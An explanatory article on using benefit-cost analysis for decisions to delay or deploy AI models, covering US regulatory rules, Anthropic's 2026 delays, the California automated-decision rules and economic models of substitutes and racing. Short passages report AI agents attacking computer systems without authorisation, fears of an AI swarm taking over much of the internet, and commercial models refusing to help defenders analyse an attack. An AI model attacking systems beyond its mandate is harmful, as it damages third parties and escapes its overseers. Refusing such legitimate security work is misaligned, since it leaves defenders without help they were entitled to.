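# Benefit-cost analysis of decisions to delay or deploy AI systems

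## What benefit-cost analysis does and which AI decisions it is asked to judge

Benefit-cost analysis, also called cost-benefit analysis, compares a decision's total gains and losses, valued in money, against what would happen without it. Governments use it mainly to judge regulations and public works. For instance, an agency that wants stronger car roofs compares the price of the extra steel with the value of preventing deaths and injuries. The same method can be applied to decisions about artificial intelligence. A company with a finished AI model can release it now, delay it or never release it, and each option helps some people and hurts others. A government can also make that choice for the company.

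Benefit-cost analysis is difficult to apply to capable AI systems because their benefits may be enormous in total yet small for each of the many people who share them, while the risks include a chance of disaster that may or may not be tiny. Some researchers think the possible disasters include human extinction. Analysts developed the method for decisions about things like car roofs, and how much of it applies to AI is an open question.

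### The steps, with a small example

Suppose a regulator is thinking of requiring six months of security tests on a finished AI model that manages household finances. The numbers here are invented.

The analyst lists the options: no requirement, six months of tests, or a ban. A real analysis would add shorter and longer test periods. The analyst then describes the baseline, which is what would happen if the regulator did nothing. In the example, the company would release the model tomorrow. *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a primer from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), condenses the official American method into numbered steps and puts the baseline directly after a description of the need for the rule.

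Then the analyst counts the effects of each option relative to the baseline and values them by willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to obtain a benefit or avoid a harm. Four million households would use the model, and each would pay $10 a month more than the subscription price. That extra $10 is consumer surplus, the value users get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Assume that a better product replaces this one on the same date whether or not the company delays release, so households never recover the six months of use. They then lose $240 million, and the company loses another $10 million in testing costs and forgone profit.

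On the other side is a flaw. Without tests there is a 20 percent chance that, two years from now, the model leaks the financial records of 10 million people, at a cost of $200 to each, or $2 billion in all. The tests would cut that chance to 5 percent. Fifteen percent of $2 billion is $300 million. (Had the flaw threatened lives, the analyst would have used the value of a statistical life, or VSL: what people pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut, about $10 million in US practice.)

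The $300 million lies two years off, and analysts count later money for less. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which they scale future gains and losses down to present value, the amount after discounting to today. At an illustrative 3 percent a year, $300 million becomes 300/1.03², or about $283 million. The lost six months are close enough to the present to leave alone. So the requirement gains $283 million, costs $250 million, and comes out $33 million ahead. In general form:

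Net present value = Σ (Bₜ − Cₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ

where Bₜ and Cₜ are the expected benefits and costs in year t, measured against the baseline, r is the discount rate, and the sum runs over all the years in which the decision makes a difference.

The last step is to check how easily the answer changes. If the tests cut the chance of a leak by 10 percentage points instead of 15, the requirement loses about $60 million. The analyst can also use break-even analysis, which calculates how large an uncertain quantity must be for gains to equal losses, instead of estimating the quantity itself. Here the break-even cut is 13.3 points. The regulator then needs to judge only whether the tests would do better than that, which is easier than estimating the exact cut but still hard.

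### The test behind the sum

A positive total means that the people who gain from the decision could compensate the people who lose and still be better off. Economists trace this interpretation to Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks at the end of the 1930s. In the example, the tests are worth about $28 to each of the 10 million people whose records are at risk, if they value a risk at its average cost. If each paid $25, the resulting $250 million would be enough to give every household $60 for its six lost months and cover the company's losses, and everyone at risk would still be about $3 ahead.

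Nobody collects the $25, because the test requires only that the payment be possible. The oldest complaint against the test is that a household that loses $60 is still worse off, even if others could have compensated it. Defenders reply that most people will gain more often than they lose across many decisions, and that taxes and benefits are a better way to help the losers than distorting the analysis of each rule. These replies are weaker when the losses are large and repeatedly fall on the same group. Willingness to pay also depends on having money, so an equal harm counts for less when it falls on the poor. Some analysts correct for this with distributional weights, multipliers that make a dollar count for more when it goes to a poorer person.

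### The American rules

No general rule requires a company to do a benefit-cost analysis before it releases a model, but US executive agencies must do one for major regulations. President Clinton's Executive Order 12866 has required this since 1993, and *Guidance Is Not Enough* (Robinson, 2025) traces earlier forms of the requirement back more than 40 years. The Office of Management and Budget oversees the analyses, and its Circular A-4 explains how to do them.

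The 2003 version of the handbook stood for two decades. In April 2023 OMB published a draft revision and received 4,492 comments, of which only 185 were unique and substantive, by a count that Robinson cites. The final text, OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023), came out that November and rescinded the 2003 version. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025) lists its provisions, including a default discount rate of 2 percent, an option to apply distributional weights, and advice to take a global view of costs and benefits in some cases. The revision applied to newly proposed rules from March 2024 and to remaining final rules from January 2025. On January 31, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), which told OMB to revoke the revision and restore the 2003 text. OMB did so in February.

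For AI, the loss of the global view may matter most. Under the 2003 circular, agencies focus on effects on US citizens and residents and report effects abroad separately. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population, so if an AI model helped someone start a pandemic, most of the deaths would be reported outside the main analysis.

Other parts of the 2025 order could matter more to an AI rule than the choice of circular. An agency that issues a new regulation must name at least ten existing ones for repeal and offset the new costs with the savings, and each agency has a yearly ceiling on the costs it may add. These limits are based only on costs, so the agency would have to meet them even for the test requirement in the example, whose benefits exceed its costs by $33 million. The order exempts regulations that concern a military, national security, homeland security or foreign affairs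 function, and an agency might well try to claim that exemption for AI testing.

The mandate was still in force in late 2026, but its scope was disputed. *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck 2026) quotes Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant, two scholars at the Tax Law Center who want tax and benefit rules exempted. *Reforming regulation*, the Hamilton Project's announcement of an October event on the same proposal, says the conventions of formal analysis do not make sense for such rules and end up slowing and distorting them. An agency drafting an AI rule would start from the restored 2003 text and anything OMB has since written under the 2025 order, which calls for further guidance on measuring costs.

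Benefit-cost analysis is often incomplete even when AI is not involved. Robinson notes that the analyses of many major regulations lack reasonably complete estimates of benefits and costs, and that some contain no numerical estimate of benefits.

### The decisions

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, faced several choices that such an analysis might inform. It had paused the general release of new frontier models (the most capable ones) and put off the full internal use of another, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). It also moved the pretraining of its next model, the first and longest stage of building one, from November to January at the earliest. The company said that this delay let it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, which is the kind of benefit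 an analyst would weigh against the cost of waiting.

A regulator may decide whether to require tests before an AI system is deployed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory tests in June 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), they would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

The most ambitious option is for a government to slow all frontier AI development. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published at the end of November, turned this into principles for legislation. One is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first,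 during which a company may not use a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period for itself as an experiment. The wording restricts research use but not sales, so customers could in principle use the new model during the wait, and the main cost would be that its successors arrive later.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, responded to the essay for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In the group's model, a 60-to-90-day wait applied to every improvement from January 2027 delays the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that the uncertainty around these medians is wide. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*,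 used the same group's model and estimated a delay of about four months for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The delay is this short because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. If these estimates are roughly right, the proposed wait would produce a much shorter delay than the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

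Lifland thinks even two years would be far too short to make the risk very small. Lifland writes that "many years of slowdown are required" and thinks an international agreement is probably necessary too, because the American lead over China is nowhere near that long. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, try hard to negotiate an agreement, and resume only if China refused, going as slowly as the race allowed. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, arguing that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, that its benefits are great, and that safe AI is within reach.

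In benefit-cost terms, they disagree mostly about how fast the risk falls with each month of delay and about the baseline, meaning what China does if America slows down. Both want to avoid the catastrophe, so agreeing on its severity would not bring them much closer. If safety research takes many years to reduce the risk, a 90-day wait could fail a benefit-cost test that a much longer one would pass.

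Amodei also argues in the November essay that it is a mistake to treat building AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the chance depends on how carefully people build it. Whatever the right length of delay, an analyst should therefore estimate a separate probability of catastrophe for each option, such as "release" and "release after tests".

Who does the analysis also matters. Lifland wants governments to be able to block models, despite the contested judgment calls this would involve, because the alternative is trusting companies to weigh their own activities in the public's interest. A company has reason to undercount harm to outsiders, which tempts it to release too early. But it also collects only part of what its product is worth to users, which encourages it to release too late. Benefit-cost analysis is supposed to count both the harm to outsiders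 and the full value to users.

### Where the method strains

Unlike the household-finance example, these decisions involve diffuse benefits, unknown probabilities, irreversible loss, and effects too large to treat as small changes.

Benefit-cost analyses can easily leave out benefits that are spread across many people. In September Amodei wrote of a father who died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and predicted that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If that is even partly right, people will die because of a delay who would otherwise have lived, but nobody can name them in advance. A cure that comes a year late is also usually not investigated, as a disaster linked to a particular company would be. An analysis that leaves out the harm from late cures will favour waiting without good reason.

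The example also assumed that the tests cut the chance of a leak from 20 percent to 5 percent. Analysts can count past cases of data leaks, but they have very little to count for AI systems escaping control. Amodei reasons largely from one incident in 2026, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If the damage were $300 billion, the expected loss would be $3 billion at a chance of 1 in 100 and $30 million at a chance of 1 in 10,000, and an analyst might struggle to rule out either. The problem is worse if the possible damage has a fat tail, meaning that the probability of an outcome falls only slowly as the outcome gets more extreme, because a few very unlikely cases can then account for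 most of the expected loss.

The compensation test stops making sense for an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, because nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. A company that holds a model back can usually release it later, but it cannot reverse a catastrophe. Waiting therefore has option value, which is the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. This asymmetry is only partial, because the deaths of patients during the delay are also irreversible.

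Willingness to pay works as a measure of value when a decision barely changes people's incomes or the prices they face. Someone might pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, but almost nobody has the $10 million they would need to pay at the same rate to escape certain death. Large gains are also hard to value. If AI made everyone five times richer, the last dollar of that gain would be worth much less to them than a dollar is today, so adding up the dollars at face value would overstate the gain. The size of the overstatement depends on relative risk aversion, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer.

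## Setting the baseline: what happens if the system is held back

The baseline in the household-finance example took only a sentence because the company was about to release the model and no competitor offered anything similar. Few real AI decisions are that simple. If one developer holds a system back, another may release something like it within months, and the analyst has to predict when and who will be able to use it.

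### How California analysed its rules on automated decisions

In 2024 the California Privacy Protection Agency proposed rules that would make businesses audit their cybersecurity and assess the risks of some uses of personal data. Businesses would also have to tell people when an automated system made important decisions about them, such as whether to offer a job or a loan, and in many cases let them opt out. California requires an economic assessment of any regulation with an impact above $50 million in a year. Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024) wrote the assessment of these rules, *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, for the agency.

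In the baseline, California does not adopt the new rules, its economy grows as the state's Department of Finance forecasts, every business obeys existing law, and legislators pass nothing new. Only duties that go beyond existing law count as effects of the rules. For example, a section on insurance companies spelled out what the law already required, so its economic impact was zero.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* (2024) compares the proposed regulations with a weaker package and a stronger one. It estimates that the proposed regulations would cost about 52,000 businesses $3.5 billion in the first year and about $1 billion a year afterwards, mostly in staff time. The rules on automated decisions account for $835 million of the first-year cost.

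The analysts put a dollar value on only one benefit, a reduction in cybercrime, which they attributed to the audits and risk assessments. They found no reliable way to value less discrimination, more transparency or more control over personal data. So the part of the package that most concerns AI had a cost of $835 million but no dollar figure for its benefits. For the stronger package, the agency could estimate the extra cost but not the extra benefit.

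The cybercrime estimate depends heavily on the baseline. Behnke and colleagues took the losses that Californians reported to the FBI for seven crimes between 2016 and 2023 and extended the trend. Without the rules, reported losses would rise from $2.4 billion in 2027 to $105.2 billion in 2036. The analysts assumed that victims report only 20 percent of losses, a figure based on the victims of a single ransomware group, and that the rules would cut losses by 12.6 percent:

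2027: $2.4 billion × 5 × 0.126 = $1.5 billion

2036: $105.2 billion × 5 × 0.126 = $66.3 billion

The 44-fold rise in the baseline produces most of the benefit, and the method used to calculate it looks wrong. The analysts divided total percentage growth by the number of years to get a yearly rate, then must have compounded that rate, because losses could not otherwise rise 44-fold in nine years. If losses tripled in seven years, for example, this method would give a rate of 29 percent a year, although compound growth of 17 percent is enough to triple them. Over the next 13 years, losses would grow about 26-fold at 29 percent, but less than eightfold at 17 percent.

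The 12.6 percent is also doubtful. It comes from an IBM survey in which data breaches cost that much more than average at organisations that broke many security rules. The analysts used this figure to estimate the benefits, even though they assumed that businesses already obeyed existing law when they estimated the costs.

Genest and Williams (2024), in *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*, expected the rules to produce a substantial net loss in both the short and the long term. The California Chamber of Commerce, whose members would pay many of the costs, commissioned their review. The agency put the ten-year cost of the original proposal at $9.7 billion. By a rough break-even calculation, the rules would recover that cost if they cut cybercrime losses by about 0.6 percent on the official trend, or by about 8 percent if losses stayed at their 2027 level. A reasonable person could easily believe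 the rules would achieve the smaller cut but doubt they would achieve the larger one.

The California Privacy Protection Agency narrowed the rules in May 2025, partly by limiting them to technology that replaces human decision-making or nearly does. *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, reports that the ten-year cost estimate fell to $4.8 billion. Some of that drop came from a change in the baseline. In its final statement of reasons, the agency argued that existing law already required reasonable security, so every business should already be using a recognised security framework. Audits take 30 percent fewer hours at businesses that use one, and the agency now applied that reduction to all businesses.

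The estimated benefits, meanwhile, went up. The table gives the ten-year totals. For the 2024 proposal, the cost is the California Privacy Protection Agency's figure as Davis Wright Tremaine reports it, and the benefit is ten times the agency's yearly average. The other figures come from the agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* of August 2025.

| Option | Ten-year cost | Ten-year benefit in money |
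|---|---|---|
| Rules as proposed in 2024 | $9.7 billion | about $190 billion |
| Rules as adopted in 2025 | $4.8 billion | $282 billion |
| Weaker alternative | $7.8 billion | $60 billion |
| Stronger alternative | $19.6 billion | $186 billion |

The adopted rules are narrower than the proposal, yet their estimated benefit is almost $100 billion larger. Most of the increase seems to come from moving the ten-year window forward by one year, which removed 2027, worth $1.5 billion, and added 2037, worth $111 billion. The estimates for the alternatives also look odd, since the weaker one costs more than the adopted rules and the stronger one has smaller benefits. Presumably the agency updated the figures for its own rules and left the others as they were in 2024. If so, the options have different baselines and their estimates aren't comparable.

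### Decisions that nobody has to analyse

California analysed these rules because an agency proposed them. If the agency had proposed nothing, nobody would have had to estimate the cost of doing nothing. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, argues that the same gap in the federal system is the main reason benefit-cost analysis has done so little about catastrophic risks.

Federal agencies choose which problems to work on under pressure from courts, Congress, the White House and interest groups. Once an agency has drafted a rule, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the Office of Management and Budget, reviews its analysis. OIRA can ask for changes or stop a bad rule, but it rarely asks why an agency has not written a better one, and courts almost never do. Inaction is therefore the baseline for every proposal, and no official has to defend it as a choice.

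This would matter less if agencies regulated everything they could, because review would then only need to hold them back. Livermore doubts that they do, especially for catastrophic risks. No agency has clear responsibility for advanced AI. Most of the people a global catastrophe would harm live abroad or are not yet born, so they cannot vote in American elections. People also tend to ignore small yearly chances, even though these add up. In Livermore's example, an asteroid strike with a one-in-a-million chance each year has about a 5 percent chance of happening over 50,000 years.

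Livermore's remedy is a Catastrophic Risk Review. The president would order it, and OIRA would run it with a group drawn from other agencies, taking public comment at least once. The reviewers would list catastrophic risks, look for measures whose benefits exceed their costs, and recommend them to agencies or Congress. These measures could include research funding and new laws as well as regulations. After clearing the backlog, the reviewers would update the list periodically.

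There are modest precedents. Under George W. Bush, OIRA sent agencies about a dozen public letters asking them to act, one of which helped bring about trans fat labels on food. Under Barack Obama, agencies reviewed their existing rules and found several hundred possible changes that were expected to save billions of dollars. Livermore concedes that this effort may have displaced more valuable work. A review would also need extra staff, and any AI rule it recommended would now be subject to the cost ceilings of the 2025 order. Livermore criticises an earlier, milder version of those limits, which made agencies repeal two rules for each new one, for ignoring benefits.

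Livermore thinks better institutions matter more than better methods, since many useful measures would pass even with today's methods. That may be right for pandemics or asteroids, where the hazard does not depend on a competitor's product plans. For AI, a review would require a forecast of what happens without a rule, and that forecast would be hard to make.

### When someone else supplies the same capability

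Suppose a regulator considers holding back a hypothetical model for 12 months. Each month, the model would give users $100 million of benefits and cause $150 million of harm through misuse (both figures are invented). If nobody else offers anything similar, the delay prevents $1.8 billion of harm and forgoes $1.2 billion of benefits, for a net benefit of $600 million.

Now suppose that criminals find an equally good substitute after four months and ordinary users find one after eight. The delay prevents only four months of harm, worth $600 million, and costs eight months of benefits, worth $800 million, for a net loss of $200 million. Substitutes reduce both the harm a delay prevents and the benefits it forgoes, and the result depends on whether criminals or ordinary users find them first.

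Substitutes for a system that is held back tend to get cheaper. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a study for the research organisation RAND, observes that once a developer has demonstrated a capability, the cost of reproducing it falls as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. Actors acquire the capability when it is worth more to them than it costs, so as the cost falls, more of them want it and policing them takes more work. Export controls and similar measures raise the cost and delay the spread, but may not contain the capability permanently.

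How long these controls delay copying depends on how fast the cost of copying falls. A control that doubles the cost delays copying by one year if the cost halves every year, but by less than four months if it falls tenfold every year. Sytsma recommends using that time to protect whatever else an attacker needs to cause harm with a model, since those inputs may stay scarce after the models are widespread.

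The effect of past controls is hard to judge because a benefit-cost analyst has to estimate what would have happened without them. An opinion article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls American chip controls a cautionary tale because the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed during three years of restrictions. The article compares the gap before and after the controls, but the gap might have narrowed faster without them.

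A rival's progress may also depend on the release decision. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) describes how Chinese developers train their models on the answers of American ones, a practice called distillation, and says this gives them faster and larger gains. To the extent that this is true, withholding a model altogether slows the development of its substitutes, and an analyst who treats the rival's schedule as fixed would underestimate the effect of the delay.

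### Who waits longest for a substitute

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, turns the difference in waiting times into a formal model. A developer already has an AI system that could help both attackers and defenders, for instance by finding flaws in software. It can keep the system behind a service that it controls. It can give selected defenders an early copy and publish the system later. Or it can publish the weights at once, with safeguards or with almost none. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model, and the developer cannot take them back.)

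While the developer restricts access, skilled attackers find an adequate substitute at a rate of λ_S per year and defenders at a rate of λ_D. The substitute might be a rival's model, stolen weights or a distilled copy of the hosted system. The rates are constant, so the expected wait is 1/λ. Commey's starting values are 0.95 for attackers and 0.70 for defenders, giving expected waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years.

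Someone who finds a substitute after T years has it from then on. At a discount rate of ρ, that is worth e^(−ρT)/ρ years of access in present value. Averaging over all the possible waits gives

A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

The present value of a group's access, A, rises with λ, the rate at which the group finds a substitute for the restricted system. Restriction therefore gives attackers more access than defenders, in present value, exactly when the attackers' rate, λ_S, is greater than the defenders' rate, λ_D. With Commey's discount rate of 0.35, attackers get 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders get 1.90, a difference of about two months. These are averages, and defenders still find a substitute first about 42 percent of the time.

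Release most helps the people who would otherwise have waited longest. After one year of restriction, there is a 61 percent chance that attackers have found a substitute and a 50 percent chance that defenders have. Immediate release raises the chance of access to 100 percent for both, a gain of 39 percentage points for attackers and 50 for defenders.

Defenders' larger gain in access does not by itself justify release, because each point of access may do more harm in an attacker's hands than it prevents in a defender's. If a point causes $20 million of harm through attacks and prevents $15 million through defence, release adds about $780 million of harm and prevents about $750 million. Restriction also stops nearly all opportunistic attackers, who could never steal weights or train a model, so release gives them almost the whole capability. And nobody can undo publishing the weights if it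 turns out to be a mistake.

Commey's full model includes these effects. At the starting values, the best policy gives selected defenders a head start of 1.72 years before publication and scores −1.07 in arbitrary units of welfare. Immediate release with safeguards scores −1.11, controlled access −1.46, and release with almost no safeguards −1.96. Commey warns against reading the 1.72 years as a recommendation because it is close to the model's two-year limit.

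The numbers behind this ranking are illustrative, and one of them matters especially for catastrophic risk. Commey assigns safeguarded release a one-time cost of 0.38 for the harm caused by its irreversibility. If that cost were about 0.73, safeguarded release would do no better than controlled access, but the main sensitivity test varies it only between 0.15 and 0.65. Someone who thinks the released weights might contribute to an existential catastrophe would want a much higher number. The model can't be used to estimate that number, because it takes the cost of catastrophe as an input.

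Controlled access is best in 18 percent of the 2,048 combinations of inputs in that test. This share falls from 25 percent in the quarter of the range where attackers find substitutes most slowly to 13 percent in the quarter where they find them fastest. It rises from 2.5 percent in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse to 38 percent in the highest. In this model, then, the result depends more on how many amateurs a release would enable to do harm than on how quickly professional attackers could find substitutes. These shares are not probabilities, and they change with the ranges chosen for the inputs. Controlled access is best in 32 percent of cases with wider ranges and 8 percent with narrower ones.

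A head start for defenders works only if they put protections in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at a rate of μ per year and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of this is

μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

Commey's starting value for μ is 2.5, or about five months on average. With that value, a three-month head start has a 42 percent chance of success and a one-year head start has a 70 percent chance. If defenders took two years on average and attackers three months, a one-year head start would have only an 11 percent chance.

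Nobody has measured these rates. The closest evidence that Commey cites comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, which found in July 2026 that the leading open-weight systems performed about as well as closed systems released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the lag was six to ten months. But the lag is measured between release dates, and a small hospital may wait much longer for a model it can run. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model 11 days after announcing it, but recommends running it on at least 64 specialised processors.

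Defenders can also lack access to models already on the market. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Commercial models refused to help its security team analyse the attack because the records contained real attack code. The team finished the analysis with an open-weight model on its own machines. One incident cannot show how often this happens, but it is a reason to measure separately how long defenders wait for access.

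The model also assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. But a single leak or foreign release could supply both at once, which would remove most of the attackers' advantage.

### When a rival could cause the same catastrophe

So far the danger has come from people who misuse a system. If the system itself might cause a catastrophe, a rival's version could cause the same one. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all human cognitive tasks. The winner takes the whole prize, and a catastrophe hits both equally. The payoffs are

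Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

where π is the chance that the system is safe, V is the value of the prize, D is the loss to each side in a catastrophe, and I is the leader's cost of deploying. Leading is better than following by πV − I. The catastrophe has cancelled out, so however bad it would be, it deters neither side.

For example, suppose the prize is $50 billion, the cost is $10 billion, the chance of safety is 90 percent and the loss to each side is $1 trillion. The leader expects to lose $65 billion and the follower $100 billion, so each side prefers to lead, although both would be better off if neither deployed. A planner who controlled both sides would not deploy until the prize exceeded $233 billion. If the loss to each side were $10 trillion, leading would still be $35 billion better than following. Tan calls the conditions in which rivals deploy at an expected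 loss the "suicide region", and it grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

This result depends on each side assuming, as its baseline, that if it waits, the other will deploy at once with the same chance of disaster. If the rival is instead further behind and does more safety work before it deploys, so that its system is 95 percent safe, the side that waits expects to lose only $50 billion, which is $15 billion better than leading. If the rival is careless and its system is only 85 percent safe, leading is better by $85 billion, and the advantage grows if the catastrophe would be worse. Tan discusses the careless rival at length because every developer that considers itself the safest has this reason to hurry.

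The catastrophe also matters again if restraint might be mutual. Let q be the chance that the rival holds back too, in which case neither side gains or loses anything. Waiting is then better when

q > (πV − I) / ((1 − π)D)

In the example, q has to exceed 35 percent when the loss is $1 trillion, but only 3.5 percent when it is $10 trillion. A larger catastrophe therefore does deter racing, provided there is some chance that the rival will respond. Tan contrasts the racing model with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race begins and mutual restraint is stable if the catastrophe is bad enough. Tan replies that the race is already under way, so each side should expect the other to accelerate. That is an empirical claim, and Anthropic's decision to delay its own models in 2026 is some evidence that developers do not always race as hard as they can.

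The cancellation also affects governments. If China were certain to deploy an equally dangerous system on the same day, an American ban would prevent no catastrophe, so a benefit-cost analysis of the ban should not count avoided catastrophe as a benefit. Tan's planner reaches a different answer only because the planner controls both rivals. Since an American regulator controls only one of them, the analysis has to include an estimate of how China would respond.

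### A checklist for judging a baseline

- Does the analyst forecast what will happen without the decision, with dates for rivals' likely releases, or simply assume that the present continues?
- Do the costs, the benefits and all the options start from the same forecast?
- How long would ordinary users, defenders, skilled attackers and amateurs each wait for a substitute that they could actually run?
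- Would holding the system back slow rivals down, hurry them up or persuade them to wait too?
- How far would the most doubtful trend or waiting time have to move before the answer changed?
- What would make the analyst redo the forecast? Commey suggests new foreign weights, a large fall in the cost of running models, or defenders who fail to deploy the protections they promised.

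## Measuring the benefits that a delay postpones

After forecasting who would get a comparable system and when, the analyst needs to value what people miss in the meantime. Estimating the loss from a three-month delay as a quarter of the annual benefit works for some kinds of benefit but is badly wrong for others.

### Three delays of the same length

Suppose a three-month delay postpones a benefit of $400 billion (an invented figure). Let d be the length of the delay in years, here 0.25, and r the discount rate, here 7 percent, as in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), a presentation for grant applicants. Postponing a benefit by d years multiplies its present value by e^(−rd). At this rate, the delay reduces the present value of every benefit it postpones by a fraction 1 − e^(−rd), or 1.735 percent.

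The benefit might come only once. For example, an AI system might help geologists find ore worth $400 billion. The ore will still be there in three months, so the delay costs about as much as three months' interest on it:

G(1 − e^(−rd)) = $400 billion × 0.01735 = about $7 billion

where G is the one-off gain. If the system instead saves its users $400 billion every year from launch, the present value of an endless stream of F per year is F/r, and the delay costs

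(F/r)(1 − e^(−rd)) = $5,714 billion × 0.01735 = about $99 billion

A three-month delay loses three months of benefit, very slightly discounted. This holds even if the benefits eventually end. If a better system replaces this one in two years, and the delay does not change that date, users still lose only the first three months of benefit.

The benefit might also start at $400 billion a year and grow by 5 percent a year from launch, perhaps because each discovery made with the system leads to others. With a growth rate of g, which has to be lower than r, the stream is worth F/(r − g), and the delay costs

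(F/(r − g))(1 − e^(−rd)) = $20,000 billion × 0.01735 = about $347 billion

About $100 billion of this is the benefit lost in the first three months, as before. The other $247 billion arises because growth starts three months late, which leaves the benefit 1.2 percent lower in every later year than it would have been without the delay.

The cost of a delay therefore depends heavily on whether the benefit starts growing only at launch. If it grows because firms learn to use the system and reorganise around it, a delay postpones that learning. If it grows because computers get cheaper or the population rises, growth continues during the delay, and the cost is only about $100 billion. Amodei's proposed waiting period is closer to the first case, because it postpones later models too.

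The third formula is also very sensitive to how long the growth lasts. Half of the $347 billion comes from benefits more than 35 years after launch, and it seems implausible that a three-month delay in 2026 would still leave anyone worse off in 2061. If the benefit grows for ten years and then levels off, the cost of the delay falls to about $144 billion. An analyst who uses the formula should at least report how the estimate changes when growth stops earlier.

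In all three cases, the $400 billion has to be the gain over the system people already use. If the new system is worth $400 billion a year to its users and their current one is worth $360 billion, the delay postpones only $40 billion a year, and its cost in the steady case falls from $99 billion to about $10 billion. It is easy to use the new system's total value by mistake, because most published estimates of the value of AI compare it with having no AI at all.

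### What people would accept to go without AI

Many people pay nothing for AI, so sales figures are a poor measure of how much they benefit. Economists can instead ask users for the smallest payment they would accept to give up a product, which is called their willingness to accept. A subscriber who gives up the product also saves the subscription fee and should take that into account, so the answer measures consumer surplus, the value beyond the price.

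In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) surveyed Americans who used generative AI, tools such as ChatGPT that produce text or images on request. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools for a month, starting the next day, in exchange for one of seven amounts between $1 and $500, chosen at random. They then estimated a demand curve from the share of people who accepted each amount. The area under the curve gives the average monthly value per user, which they multiplied by the number of users and by twelve to get an annual total.

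| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the survey | 1,491 | 1,908 |
| Average value per user per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| US users | 99 million | 115 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, a web page that tracks the same measure, puts the total at $183 billion in July 2026. In an article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated $97 billion for 2024, compared with about $7 billion of American revenue for four large AI companies. A company that looked only at its revenue would miss most of what its users lose during a delay.

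The average is more than ten times the median, so a minority of users account for most of the value. Benefit-cost analysis needs the average because it adds up everyone's gains, but a few very high valuations heavily affect that average. Brynjolfsson and colleagues capped valuations at $500, although 12 percent of respondents refused that amount. If all of those people would also have refused $1,000, raising the cap to that level would add $60 a month to the average and about $83 billion a year to the total. The researchers also counted only users aged 18 to 64, which is another reason to think the estimate is low.

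However, the offers were hypothetical. People who say they would refuse $200 might well take it if the offer were real. Researchers can reduce this problem by paying some of the participants and checking that they don't use the product. Brynjolfsson and colleagues name tests against real behaviour as a next step. They argue that any bias probably affected both surveys, in which case the rise between them is more reliable than either total.

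The larger problem for a decision to delay one model is that the survey question was about giving up all AI tools. Someone who would demand $100 to give up all of them might demand nothing to give up one, since the others would do nearly as well. The survey results partly support this. Users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude did not differ significantly in their valuations, and people who used several tools did not value AI significantly more than people who used one, after adjusting for how often they used it and other characteristics.

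Willingness to accept may also be the wrong measure for an unreleased model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues chose it because their respondents already had the tools. When nobody has the model yet, it is more natural to ask what people would pay to get it sooner, and people usually name a lower price for getting something than for giving it up.

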